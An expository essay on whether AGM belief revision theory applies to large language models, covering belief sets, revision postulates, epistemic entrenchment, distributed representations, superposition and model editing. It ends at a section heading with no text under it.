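# AGM belief revision and large language models: the problem of distributed representations

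## AGM theory and how language models hold information

AGM theory is a formal account of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new or gives up an old belief. It is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who set it out in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). The theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences and assumes that the set contains everything that follows logically from them.

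A large language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot such as ChatGPT, holds information in billions of numbers rather than in a list of sentences. Training on a vast body of text sets these numbers, which together determine what the model writes. People want to correct a model when a fact in it is wrong or out of date, and *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes that task as essentially belief revision, the subject of AGM theory. The difficulty is to say what the theory's sentences correspond to in such a model.

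AGM theory has roots in both computing and philosophy. Database programmers needed procedures for updating records that affected one another, and in 1979 Jon Doyle built truth maintenance systems, programs that track which conclusions depend on which assumptions. Philosophers, especially Isaac Levi in the 1970s, were asking what makes a change of mind rational. Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors had been studying conditional sentences, when the three began working together.

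### Belief sets and the ways to change them

For any set of sentences A, Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of A. Every sentence in A is also in Cn(A). If B contains everything in A, then Cn(B) contains everything in Cn(A), so adding premises never removes a conclusion. Drawing consequences a second time adds nothing, so Cn(Cn(A)) = Cn(A). The logic behind Cn includes at least classical logic, with its usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and "if and only if" (↔). A tautology is a sentence that is true whatever the facts. Tautologies follow even from the empty set ∅, so Cn(∅) is the set of all tautologies.

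A belief set K is a set of sentences that contains all of its own logical consequences, so K = Cn(K). Such a set is infinite, and most of its sentences are trivial. If an agent believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, for example, K also contains "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls this idealization unrealistic but useful because it simplifies the logic, and cites Levi's reading of K as what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not they have ever thought of it. Some logicians prefer to work with belief bases, which are usually finite lists of basic beliefs from which the rest follow.

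A sentence is either in K or not, with no degrees of membership. The agent accepts p if p is in K, rejects p if ¬p is in K, and has no view if neither is. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so the only inconsistent belief set is the whole language. Much of the theory is about avoiding this set, because an agent who holds it has lost every distinction between what they believed and what they did not.

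The simplest change is expansion, which adds a sentence and its consequences and removes nothing:

K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p})

Contraction, written K÷p, removes p and adds nothing. Crossing out p alone would achieve little, since other sentences in K may imply it and closure would put it straight back. Revision, written K\*p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent. The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two operations:

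K\*p = (K÷¬p) + p

To come to believe p, an agent first stops believing that p is false, and then adds p.

Expansion has an explicit formula, but contraction does not, and *Belief Revision* (Gärdenfors, 1992) shows why with a database about swans. The database contains the sentences that all European swans are white, that the bird in the trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden, and that Sweden is part of Europe. These imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. One of the four sentences has to be removed, and logic does not determine which. Someone who drops the generalization about European swans must still decide whether to keep weaker versions of it, such as "all European swans except the one in the trap are white", which the old belief set also contained.

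### The postulates for revision

No formula determines how beliefs should be revised, so the AGM approach sets conditions that any acceptable revision must meet. Six of these conditions form the basic set.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K\*p = Cn(K\*p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K\*p | The agent ends up believing the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K\*p ⊆ K+p | Revision adds nothing beyond what p and the old beliefs imply together. |
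| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K\*p = K+p | If the new sentence contradicts nothing, the agent simply adds it. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K\*p | Only a self-contradictory input can produce a contradictory result. |
| Extensionality | If (p↔q) ∈ Cn(∅), then K\*p = K\*q | Logically equivalent inputs have the same effect. |

The success postulate has drawn the most criticism. It requires the agent to accept any input, but a sensible person might find some statements too implausible to accept from anyone. Extensionality is also a strong demand on any system that works with words, though it seems milder than success. Gärdenfors says that the revision should depend on the content of the input and not on its linguistic form.

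The postulates rest on the principle of minimal change, which says that an agent should not discard information unnecessarily, because information is hard to acquire. Vacuity applies this principle to the simplest case. If K contains neither the claim that someone plays the piano nor its negation, learning that they do should leave the agent's other beliefs unchanged. Two supplementary postulates extend the principle to inputs that arrive together: K\*(p∧q) ⊆ (K\*p)+q, and if ¬q ∉ K\*p, then (K\*p)+q ⊆ K\*(p∧q). Together they mean that learning "p and q" gives the same result as revising by p and then adding q, provided q is consistent with what the agent believes after revising by p.

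Contraction has a parallel list of conditions. K÷p must be a belief set, be a subset of K, not contain p unless p is a tautology, and equal K if p was not in K. Contracting by logically equivalent sentences must give the same result. A further condition, Recovery, which is the most disputed in the field, requires that removing p and then adding it back restores everything in K.

The AGM postulates define a class of acceptable revisions rather than a single one, and Gärdenfors thinks it would be a mistake to expect logic to do more. Choosing one revision from that class requires something besides the postulates.

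### Epistemic entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposed ordering sentences by how entrenched they are, meaning how reluctantly the agent would give them up. A law of nature explains a great deal and supports many plans, so it should normally outlast a report of a single observation. Here p ≤ q means "p is at most as entrenched as q", p < q means "p is less entrenched than q", and p ⊢ q means "p logically implies q". The ordering must satisfy five postulates.

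| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r | The ordering has no loops of strict preference. |
| Dominance | If p ⊢ q, then p ≤ q | A sentence is never more entrenched than its consequences. |
| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ (p∧q) or q ≤ (p∧q) | A conjunction is as entrenched as its weaker part. |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, then p ∉ K if and only if p ≤ q for all q | Sentences the agent does not believe sit at the bottom. |
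| Maximality | If q ≤ p for all q, then p ∈ Cn(∅) | Only tautologies sit at the top. |

Closure explains dominance, which can look backwards at first. "Green is an architect in Atlanta" implies "Green is an architect". An agent can give up the first sentence and keep the second, but giving up the second means giving up the first too, which is a greater loss. Conjunctiveness rests on a similar thought. An agent can stop believing "p and q" by giving up either half, so losing the conjunction is no greater a loss than losing the less entrenched half. Entrenchment therefore differs from probability, since a conjunction can easily be less probable than each of its parts. The first three postulates imply that any two sentences are comparable. They order sentences without assigning amounts, and the order is specific to a particular belief set K, so a different belief set may have a different order.

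An ordering turns into a contraction by this rule:

q ∈ K÷p if and only if q ∈ K, and either p < (p∨q) or p ∈ Cn(∅)

The last clause is the exception for tautologies. Every belief set contains all tautologies, so an agent cannot give one up, and contracting K by one leaves K unchanged. In the main clause, "p or q" is logically equivalent to "if not p, then q", so an agent who gives up p keeps q when "if not p, then still q" is more entrenched than p.

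Gärdenfors and Makinson proved in 1988 that every ordering that satisfies the five postulates yields, through this rule, a contraction that meets the six basic conditions and the two supplementary ones for conjunctions. Conversely, one can recover the ordering from any contraction that meets all eight conditions, because p ≤ q holds exactly when p∧q is a tautology or p is missing from K÷(p∧q), the set of beliefs that remain after the agent gives up "p and q". In principle, an observer can therefore work out an agent's entrenchment ordering from its behaviour alone. An equivalent version of the theory ranks possible worlds instead of sentences, where a possible world is a complete specification of what is true and false.

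### A worked case: Arthur Green

Hase and colleagues trained a small language model on artificial sentences about people, including Arthur Green, who attended a school of architecture. In their data, people who attended such a school are likely, but not certain, to work as architects. AGM belief sets do not represent degrees of likelihood, so the example here treats the link as a plain conditional.

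Let p be "Arthur Green studied at the architecture school" and q be "Arthur Green is an architect". The agent believes p and p→q ("if Green studied there, he is an architect"), so K = Cn({p, p→q}), which contains q. The agent then learns that the source for Green's profession was worthless and wants to stop believing q without believing that q is false. The task is to find K÷q.

Dropping q while keeping both p and p→q is impossible, because the two together imply it. The rule decides between them as follows. The sentence to remove is now q, so any belief r in K stays if and only if q < (q∨r). For p, the sentence to compare with q is "p or q". For p→q, it is "q or (p→q)", which simplifies to p→q itself. Everything therefore turns on how q compares with two other sentences:

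- p stays if and only if q < (p∨q);
- p→q stays if and only if q < (p→q).

Under the entrenchment postulates, the two tests never both succeed. The conjunction of "p or q" with p→q is logically equivalent to q, so by Conjunctiveness q must be at least as entrenched as one of the two, and that one fails its test. Three patterns remain. If the agent then learns that Green is definitely not an architect, the Levi identity gives the result in each case.

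| Entrenchment | What remains in K÷q | After revising by ¬q |
|---|---|---|
| p→q above q, p∨q level with q | p→q stays, p goes | Green is not an architect and did not study at the school. |
| p∨q above q, p→q level with q | p stays, p→q goes | Green studied at the school and is not an architect. |
| Both level with q | Both go | Green is not an architect; no view on his studies. |

The first agent trusts the rule about the school's graduates more than the record of Green's education. The second trusts the record more and concludes that the school does not always produce architects. Both started with the same belief set and received the same input, and neither made a logical mistake. Nothing in p, q or the connectives is a reason to prefer one revision over the other.

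Oddly, the converse conditional q→p, "if Green is an architect, he studied at the school", survives in all three rows of contractions. The test for keeping it compares q with "q or (q→p)", which is a tautology and so always more entrenched than q. Recovery requires the conditional to survive, since the agent needs it to get p back on relearning q.

Alchourrón and colleagues had reached the same outcomes in 1985 by another construction. They considered the largest subsets of K that do not imply the unwanted sentence, used a selection function to choose the best of them, and kept what the chosen subsets have in common. For Arthur Green there are exactly two such subsets, Cn({p↔q}) and Cn({p}). Choosing the first gives the first row of the table, choosing the second gives the second row, and choosing both gives the third. An agent who always chooses just one subset, to lose as little as possible,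 ends up with an opinion on every sentence in the language after revising by a sentence that contradicts K, even on sentences they were unsure of before. If the agent instead always keeps only what all the subsets share, such a revision leaves only the new sentence and its consequences. In the third row, for example, a correction about Green's job removes everything about his education. Sensible revisions usually fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends on the selection function or the entrenchment ordering.

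The theory requires that ordering, which expresses preferences over beliefs, but gives little guidance on how to obtain it from users, data or experts. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of attempts to build working systems, lists this among the main obstacles to implementation and adds that exact AGM revision is computationally intractable in the worst case. These difficulties arise even in programs that store their beliefs as logical formulas, which language models do not do.

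### What a language model stores

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large collection of simple units arranged in layers. Numbers pass along connections from one layer to the next, and each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever comes through. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, gives the output of a single unit as

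z = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and σ is a simple non-linear function, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero. With inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −0.2, and b = 0.1, the unit passes on 0.2. A language model performs this sort of arithmetic an enormous number of times for each word it writes.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain how a language model processes and generates text. The model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers. In the transformer, the dominant design, every layer updates these lists by mixing in information from other tokens, so that the numbers for "it" come to reflect the noun that "it" refers to. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Given the prompt (the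 text supplied to the model) "Arthur Green works as an", it might assign 0.7 to "architect", 0.1 to "engineer" and small amounts to thousands of others. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Training produces the model's weights without anyone entering facts as explicit statements. The model predicts the next token in a passage, poorly at first, a procedure measures the error, and an optimization algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This process repeats over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on human rankings of its responses, so that it works as an assistant instead of just continuing text.

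A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but its activations, the numbers its units compute to predict the next token, vary with the prompt. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory therefore distinguishes the content stored in the weights from the content of the activations. If a model completes the sentence about Green correctly with no help from the prompt, it draws on its parametric knowledge, the information it can produce from the weights alone. But the pattern of activations that stands for Green and his profession exists only while the model is processing text about him.

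### Distributed representation

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) is the classic account of this kind of storage. It contrasts distributed representations with local ones, in which each unit stands for one thing. A local network has one unit for chimpanzees and another for gorillas, and its wiring mirrors the structure of the knowledge it stores. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each item, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items. Each connection strength also helps to store many patterns, so the memory of one item can't be traced to a single place.

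Their example is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. A simpler version with three units shows the arithmetic. The first unit is active for every ape, the second for chimpanzees only, and the third for gorillas only. Each unit connects to an output for "likes onions" with a weight that starts at zero. Teaching the network the fact about chimpanzees raises the weights of the two active units by 0.5 each, which brings the output for chimpanzees to 1. The output for gorillas also rises to 0.5, though nobody has taught the network anything about gorillas.

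Suppose the next lesson is that gorillas do not like onions. The same procedure lowers the first and third weights by 0.25 each. The value for gorillas falls to 0, which is correct, but the value for chimpanzees also falls, to 0.75. Repeating both lessons in turn brings the weights ever closer to ⅓, ⅔ and −⅓, which fit both facts. No single weight stores the sentence "chimpanzees like onions". The first weight contributes to both facts, so changing it affects both.

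Hinton and colleagues consider this spread to similar items an advantage. A person who learns something about chimpanzees usually adjusts their expectations about gorillas too, and a distributed network does this without any extra mechanism. When the items are unrelated, the same effect is unwanted and is called interference. Large networks limit interference by changing very many weights very slightly. The small changes add up for the pattern being stored and mostly cancel out for unrelated ones.

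In AGM theory, what changes along with p depends on logical relations and entrenchment, whereas in the toy network it depends on which patterns share units. Patterns that share units may also be ones that sensible inference would connect, as with the apes, but nothing guarantees this.

A distributed system may still have beliefs that behave like sentences. Hinton and colleagues regard distributed representations as a way of implementing more abstract schemes, such as semantic networks, in which labelled links join concepts, rather than as a rival to them. They add that the abstract description may capture only the coarse features of what the network does. Similarly, a database can contain many sentences even though the memory chips it runs on contain none. But the database was designed with an exact procedure for reading its records out of the chips, and no one has designed such a procedure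 for a language model.

### Three places to make a change

Suppose a language model generates the claim that Arthur Green is an architect, and someone wants to stop it from doing so. They can change the weights, the prompt or an external store, and an AGM operation means something different in each case.

Model editing changes a language model's weights. In the standard form that Hase and colleagues describe, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as Arthur Green, occupation, architect. The procedure adjusts the weights, for instance by a little further training, until a prompt like "Arthur Green's occupation is" produces the desired new answer. Researchers hope that related answers will change where they should and that unrelated ones will not, but the procedure directly ensures only the one output. The effect on other answers depends on how the same weights contribute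 to different answers. The change lasts and affects every later conversation with the edited model.

A correction in the prompt does not change the model's weights. If a user writes that Green is a teacher, that text changes the activations, and therefore the next-token probabilities, for as long as it is present. In a new conversation without the correction, the model returns to the old answer. Adding a sentence in this way is easy, but removing one is harder, as Park, Lim and Choi (2026) explain in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* When a user tells the model to disregard an earlier statement, that statement remains in the conversation, along with any answer the model based on it. A symbolic program would delete the premise and recompute what follows from the others. The language model has to match the instruction to the right piece of text and suppress that text's influence,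 and nothing ensures that it then reassesses the conclusion.

The remaining option is to keep information outside the model, in a collection of documents or a database from which a search program copies relevant passages into the prompt. Deleting the record about Green removes it from this store entirely. But the store affects the model only through the prompt, and the weights still contain whatever training put there. Hase and colleagues cite a proposal to update document stores instead of editing models, and note that its proponents recognize the risk of conflict with parametric knowledge. If the records list Green as a teacher but the weights favour "architect", the answer a user gets may depend on whether the search found the right page.

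### What could play the part of K

AGM theory describes how a belief set, K, should change. Applying it to a language model first requires specifying which sentences are in K for that model at a given moment. The model's weights are numbers rather than sentences, so at best they determine K indirectly, through some rule that maps them to beliefs.

The obvious way to assign a belief set K to a model is to go by its behaviour. Aravanis does this exactly for simple networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Boolean functions describe the input-output behaviour of such a network, and a collection of belief sets can express those functions in propositional logic. Training then appears as a series of steps from one belief set to the next. This proves that numerical weights can determine a belief set, but the proof depends on outputs that are plainly yes or no and on inputs with a fixed logical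 meaning.

A language model offers neither. Its outputs are probabilities, and they may shift when a user rewords the question, whereas Extensionality requires that wording make no difference. Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express 80 per cent confidence in two ways, by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by giving a probability near 1 to the statement that it is 80 per cent sure. It is also unclear whose beliefs the answers would express. The model might be an agent with its own beliefs, a simulator of the many authors whose text it learned from, each with different beliefs, or a kind of database that isn't meant to be consistent.

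An observer could also try to read K from the model's activations, where some pattern might separate the sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Or K could be the text in the prompt or the external store. That text consists of sentences, so a program could apply AGM operations to it directly, but K would then exclude the model's parametric knowledge.

*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) argues that looking for individual beliefs in a language model's weights is bound to disappoint. It claims that when a system stores knowledge as statistical associations between strings, nobody can isolate a belief and update it on its own, and similarity takes the place of logical consequence. The paper says a pure language model would refute this argument if its degrees of belief stayed coherent under paraphrase and translation and across everything those beliefs entail. It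 also allows that fragments of a more orderly framework may already exist implicitly in the weights. If they do, it is unclear whether they form a belief set, which would require a definite answer to whether "Arthur Green is an architect" belongs to it.

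## The argument that language models have no beliefs to revise

Sceptics hold that a language model has no beliefs of the kind AGM theory describes, so changing its weights, however useful, does not revise anything. They can grant that models answer many questions correctly, but they argue that each weight helps encode a great many facts and that no part of the model is the belief that Arthur Green is an architect.

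### What AGM theory requires of a system

AGM theory makes five demands on anything whose beliefs it describes:

1. For every sentence, there is a yes-or-no fact about whether it is in K.
2. K contains everything that follows logically from its members.
3. The system can lose one belief while unrelated beliefs stand.
4. The entrenchment ordering ranks logically equivalent sentences alike.
5. New information arrives as a sentence.

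A language model outputs probabilities, so it gives a yes-or-no answer only after someone has chosen a prompt and a cut-off. Suppose a model gives "architect" a probability of 0.7 after one question about Green and 0.4 after a rewording. With a cut-off of 0.5, the sentence is in the belief set K under the first wording but not the second, and nothing in the weights determines which wording to use. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) grants that on many issues a model's verdict depends on the prompt, which suggests that the model makes different judgments at different times.

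Closure fares no better. No step of training checks whether the outputs for p and p→q fit the output for q. Where the three do agree, they agree because their patterns overlap or because the training text was consistent. Chalmers describes a model that researchers edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It went on to advise people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". (Levi's reading of K as a set of commitments would excuse the model here, since people also miss consequences of what they believe.)

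Logicians have criticized their own proposals for failing to keep beliefs separable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a form of contraction, severe withdrawal, that avoids the disputed Recovery condition. Its flaw is that for any two beliefs that are not tautologies, giving up at least one of them means losing the other. A scholar who believes that her car is outside the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to drop either belief and keep the other. In a language model, changing one belief may disturb others because they share weights. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports an experiment with a model trained on artificial facts about entities arranged in rings. The model's internal representations came to mirror the rings. Editing one fact, about which entity stands to the right of another, succeeded, but it broke up the ring structure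 and made the model worse at the rest of its task.

The fourth demand, that logically equivalent sentences be equally entrenched, follows from Dominance. If p and q are equivalent, each implies the other, so p ≤ q and q ≤ p. The nearest thing to entrenchment in a model's weights is how much they must change before an answer changes, which depends on the activations that a particular wording produces. "Green is an architect" and "It is false that Green is not an architect" produce different activations, and nothing in the model's arithmetic guarantees that the weights must change by the same amount to alter the answer to each.

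The operation K\*p takes a belief set and a sentence as input, while a training procedure takes a prompt, a target output, a step size and a number of steps. According to Hase and colleagues, current editing methods often need no more than 20 to 40 steps. A model trained for 20 steps differs from one trained for 40, and AGM theory has no way to represent that difference. Teaching a model the same sentence through different prompts also produces different weights.

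### Propositional modularity

The classic version of the sceptical argument predates language models and is about humans. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked what would follow if human memory worked like a distributed neural network. They argued that everyday psychology is committed to propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states that help to cause other beliefs and behaviour.

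Functional discreteness means that a person can gain or lose a single belief. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Semantic interpretability means that each state has a content, and that general claims about people can appeal to that content. One such claim is that people who see a dog nearby usually come to believe that there is a dog nearby.

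Ramsey and colleagues illustrate the causal part with Inspector Clouseau, who hears the butler claim that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would let him conclude that the butler is lying. According to everyday psychology, there is a fact about which one he used, even if he has long held both.

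They then built a network for which such questions seem to have no answer. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input was a sentence in a 16-digit code, with the first eight digits for the animal and the last eight for the property. "Dogs" was 11000011 and "have fur" was 00001111. The training set contained ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified some sentences outside the training set, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

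A conventional program would store each of these facts in its own record. In Network A, many weights and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each of them helps to encode many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular sentence played a part in a given answer. They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference represented the added fact. Both networks, and indefinitely many others, could model someone who believes that dogs have fur, but when described in terms of units and weights, these networks have nothing in common that could appear in a scientific law.

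They concluded that if networks like these give the best account of human memory, then beliefs, like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, do not exist. The conclusion also requires that the networks' storage is widely distributed, that their individual hidden units have no natural interpretation, and that they model thinking itself rather than the machinery that carries it out. The last condition excludes the view of Hinton and colleagues that distributed patterns can implement a more abstract scheme.

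AGM theory requires less than propositional modularity. The contents of K÷p, the belief set that remains after giving up p, depend on which sentences are in K and how entrenched they are, not on which of them led to a particular inference. So even if the sceptic is right about Clouseau's case, AGM is unaffected. The threat to AGM comes from the claim that no state of the network both has a particular sentence as its content and can be lost separately. Network A is an awkward example even for that claim, because its outputs divide the sentences it was trained on quite sharply into accepted and rejected.

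### Replies to the 1990 argument

One reply identifies a belief with a pattern of activation. When Network A received "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units had activations of 21, 75, 73 and 12 percent, a definite state corresponding to that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last, since people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas a network has only one activation pattern at a time.

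Their critics then proposed that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that dispositions last but denied that each is a separate cause. The network's disposition to respond one way to the sentence about the train is inseparable from its disposition to respond another way to the sentence about the hotel, so neither can be active without the other.

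Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objected to how Ramsey and colleagues inferred that a network's representation of a sentence has no causal role from the fact that no discrete part of the network represents it. The inference holds only if a representation must be a discrete part to have a causal role, and they gave no argument for that. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a single thing with a distinct effect, although its chemical structure may be an arbitrary jumble in biochemical terms. Egan also points out that even people rarely lose one belief at a time. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that nobody can ring him. AGM theory allows for some of this, since giving up p means giving up every belief that implies p.

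Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, also replied to the argument, which they took to assume that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, everything else they encode is active too. They built a small network as a counterexample. Egan cites it as a case in which a single distributed representation can be added or deleted. It remains disputed whether the parts of the network that act separately are also the distributed parts.

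In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) replies to a related objection from the philosopher Martin Davies. Davies held that a system tacitly knows a fact only if a single internal mechanism handles all the inputs that concern that fact, and that distributed networks fail this test. "Coffee" produces one pattern in "drinking coffee" and another in "a cup of coffee", so the network has no common element to trigger a common mechanism. Budding answers that a language model gives words with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, and that this similarity can serve in place of a common element.

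Budding's evidence is a 2022 editing experiment by Meng and colleagues. An edit made with one prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location also changed the answers to paraphrases and left other facts largely unchanged. This supports separability, which requires one mechanism to handle many wordings. But Budding calls the evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over or affected unrelated facts, and a later study found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether the method had found where the fact was stored.

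### Superposition

The sceptic can use superposition to explain more exactly how facts share parts of a network. A feature is a property that a network's activations track, such as whether a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons (the individual units of a layer). It has too few neurons to give each feature its own, so it represents each feature as a direction, a particular mix of activity across several neurons.

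Two neurons can represent three features in this way. Features A, B and C could have the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. The readout for a feature is the sum of each neuron's activity multiplied by the matching number in the feature's direction, with negative sums set to zero.

| Features present | Activity of the two neurons | Readings for A, B and C |
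|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The reading is perfect when one feature is present, and weaker but still correct when two are. When all three are present, the signals cancel and the activity is the same as if none were. Superposition therefore works well when few features are present at once. This is usual in text, since most passages have nothing to do with bridges, Rwanda or neuroscience.

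Chalmers describes a 2024 study that tried to undo the mixing in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activity pattern as a far longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The model's patterns had over 10,000 numbers per token, while the longest rewritten list had 34 million, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the entries seemed interpretable, though Claude itself interpreted them. When the researchers amplified the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept writing about the bridge.

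Both sides can cite this result. Single neurons that serve many features are what Ramsey and colleagues meant by units without a natural interpretation, and Budding warns that intervening on shared neurons may alter several answers at once. However, the autoencoder separated much of the mixture into interpretable features. These features mostly represent concepts, whereas K contains sentences. Features for "Green" and "architect" could both be active whether the model represents that Green is an architect or that he is not. The study also concerns activations rather than weights, so a sceptic can repeat the point about kangaroos.

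### Four doubts about editable beliefs

Hase and colleagues, writing about model editing, raise four doubts about the assumption that a language model has beliefs to edit. Only some of these doubts depend on how the model stores information.

Hase and colleagues take from Jacob Andreas the idea that a language model may be a simulator of the writers it learned from rather than an agent. If so, beliefs belong only to the characters it imitates in a given context. An edit normally consists of a prompt and an answer with no speaker attached, so it is unclear whose belief the edit changes. Teaching the model that Green is a teacher might change what it writes as an encyclopedia but not what it writes as Green's neighbour. Later training rewards truthful and consistent answers, which pushes the model towards a single point of view, but nobody knows how far. When an edit fails to spread to related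 answers, the cause could be the editing method, a general lack of coherence in the model, or accurate imitation of inconsistent writers.

On the database view, the model does not itself aim to hold only true or consistent records, so whoever maintains it is at fault for any conflict. *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) explains that this matters because truth is the standard of correctness for belief, but not for every state that represents the world. Training for truthfulness again counts against comparing models to databases. So does the argument in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that attributing beliefs and intentions to models helps explain how they can use new names to refer to new things. The paper concedes that the same behaviour also supports attributing more generic representational states.

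The doubt that seems hardest to dismiss is that language models have no learned mechanism for updating beliefs. Even if a model has one coherent set of beliefs, and some setting of its weights would correspond to a rational revision of that set, there is no reason to expect a few steps of training on one answer to find that setting. Models learn from a fixed body of text and from fixed human judgments, and neither requires them to take in new information and adjust every belief it affects. Editing a model only continues the same next-token training.

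Hase and colleagues mention one opposing finding, that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative, which may be a rudimentary form of revision. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic proposed tests of whether an edited fact behaves like one learned in original training: whether the model uses it in indirectly related reasoning, keeps it when presented with counterarguments, and represents it internally in a similar way. Some implanted facts behaved much like ordinary knowledge, but those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were brittle and represented differently inside the model.

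The remaining doubt is whether a model's confidence should be read from its probabilities or its words. Say an editor wants to raise a model's confidence that Green is an architect from 80 to 95 per cent. Setting the probability of "architect" to 0.95 does not change the words that follow, which might still be "but I am only 80 per cent sure". Setting the probability of the whole reply "architect, I am 95 per cent sure" to 1 also sets the probability of "architect" to 1, so by that measure the model is now certain. Training on human preferences seems to move the expression of uncertainty from probabilities into words, but Hase and colleagues see no way to tell which of the two reflects the model's real confidence without independent knowledge of what the model knows. Even a yes-or-no K would have this problem, because an observer must choose between probabilities and words before applying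 a cut-off.

### Spread-out storage with definite contents

Encrypted and compressed databases are a counterexample to the inference from spread-out storage to the absence of beliefs. If a database that lists Arthur Green as an architect is encrypted, no part of the resulting file looks like his record. If it is compressed, one part of the file may store a phrase that hundreds of records share. The database's contents are still the same, and anyone with the right program and key can list the records, delete Green's and encrypt the rest again.

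A small example shows how thoroughly facts can share storage. Let x, y and z be three facts, each 1 if true and 0 if false, and store only the sums x+y, y+z and x+z. Each sum depends on two facts, and recovering any one fact takes all three sums. For instance, x = ((x+y) + (x+z) − (y+z))/2. If x and z are true and y is false, the sums are 1, 1 and 2. Changing them to 0, 1 and 1 retracts x but leaves y false and z true, even though two of the three sums have changed.

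Ramsey and colleagues considered a similar objection. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system could still erase only that sentence. They conceded that their networks might contain a hidden scheme of this kind and that finding it would seriously undermine their argument, but they placed the burden of proof on the critic. So the sceptic needs a second premise, that there is no stable, principled way to decode the weights into sentences.

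A "principled" decoder must not supply the sentences it is meant to find in the weights. An observer could pair any set of weights with any list of sentences by writing the list into the decoder. Similarly, if a key is as long as the encrypted text, some choice of key will turn that text into any message of the same length. An acceptable decoder must work on sentences nobody used in building it, and what it reads off should affect what the model does. "Stable" means that the verdict stays the same when a sentence is reworded or the decoder is rebuilt from different examples.

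Superposition makes the second premise more plausible without establishing it. Haybron (2000), in *The Causal and Explanatory Role of Information Stored in Connectionist Networks*, argues that if there is a problem with explaining a network's behaviour by particular stored items, it arises because the items are stored on top of one another, not because each is spread out. The three sums suggest that even storing facts on top of one another is harmless when there are enough numbers to separate them. The problem arises when there are too few, as in the last row of the superposition table, where the information about the three features is lost and no decoder could restore it.

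Whether language models have beliefs to revise is an empirical matter, and the evidence is mixed. The unstable answers and one-way edits that Chalmers describes support the sceptical view, while *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) reports internal signals that track truth well and affect behaviour when altered, though with only moderate coherence. Even a successful decoder might not be detecting beliefs, because, as *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models* (2024) points out, internal states can carry information about which sentences are true without being belief-like.

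The second premise could also hold for some sentences and fail for others. Chalmers notes that models answer many questions correctly and consistently, which suggests that they have true beliefs about at least those matters. An observer might put a sentence in K only if the model affirms it under every wording tried, and otherwise count the model as having no view. This rule yields a definite set, but the set may not be closed under logical consequence, since a model may affirm p and q separately under every wording and still affirm "p and q" under only some. The result would be closer to a belief base than to K.

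## AGM as a standard for commitments, not storage

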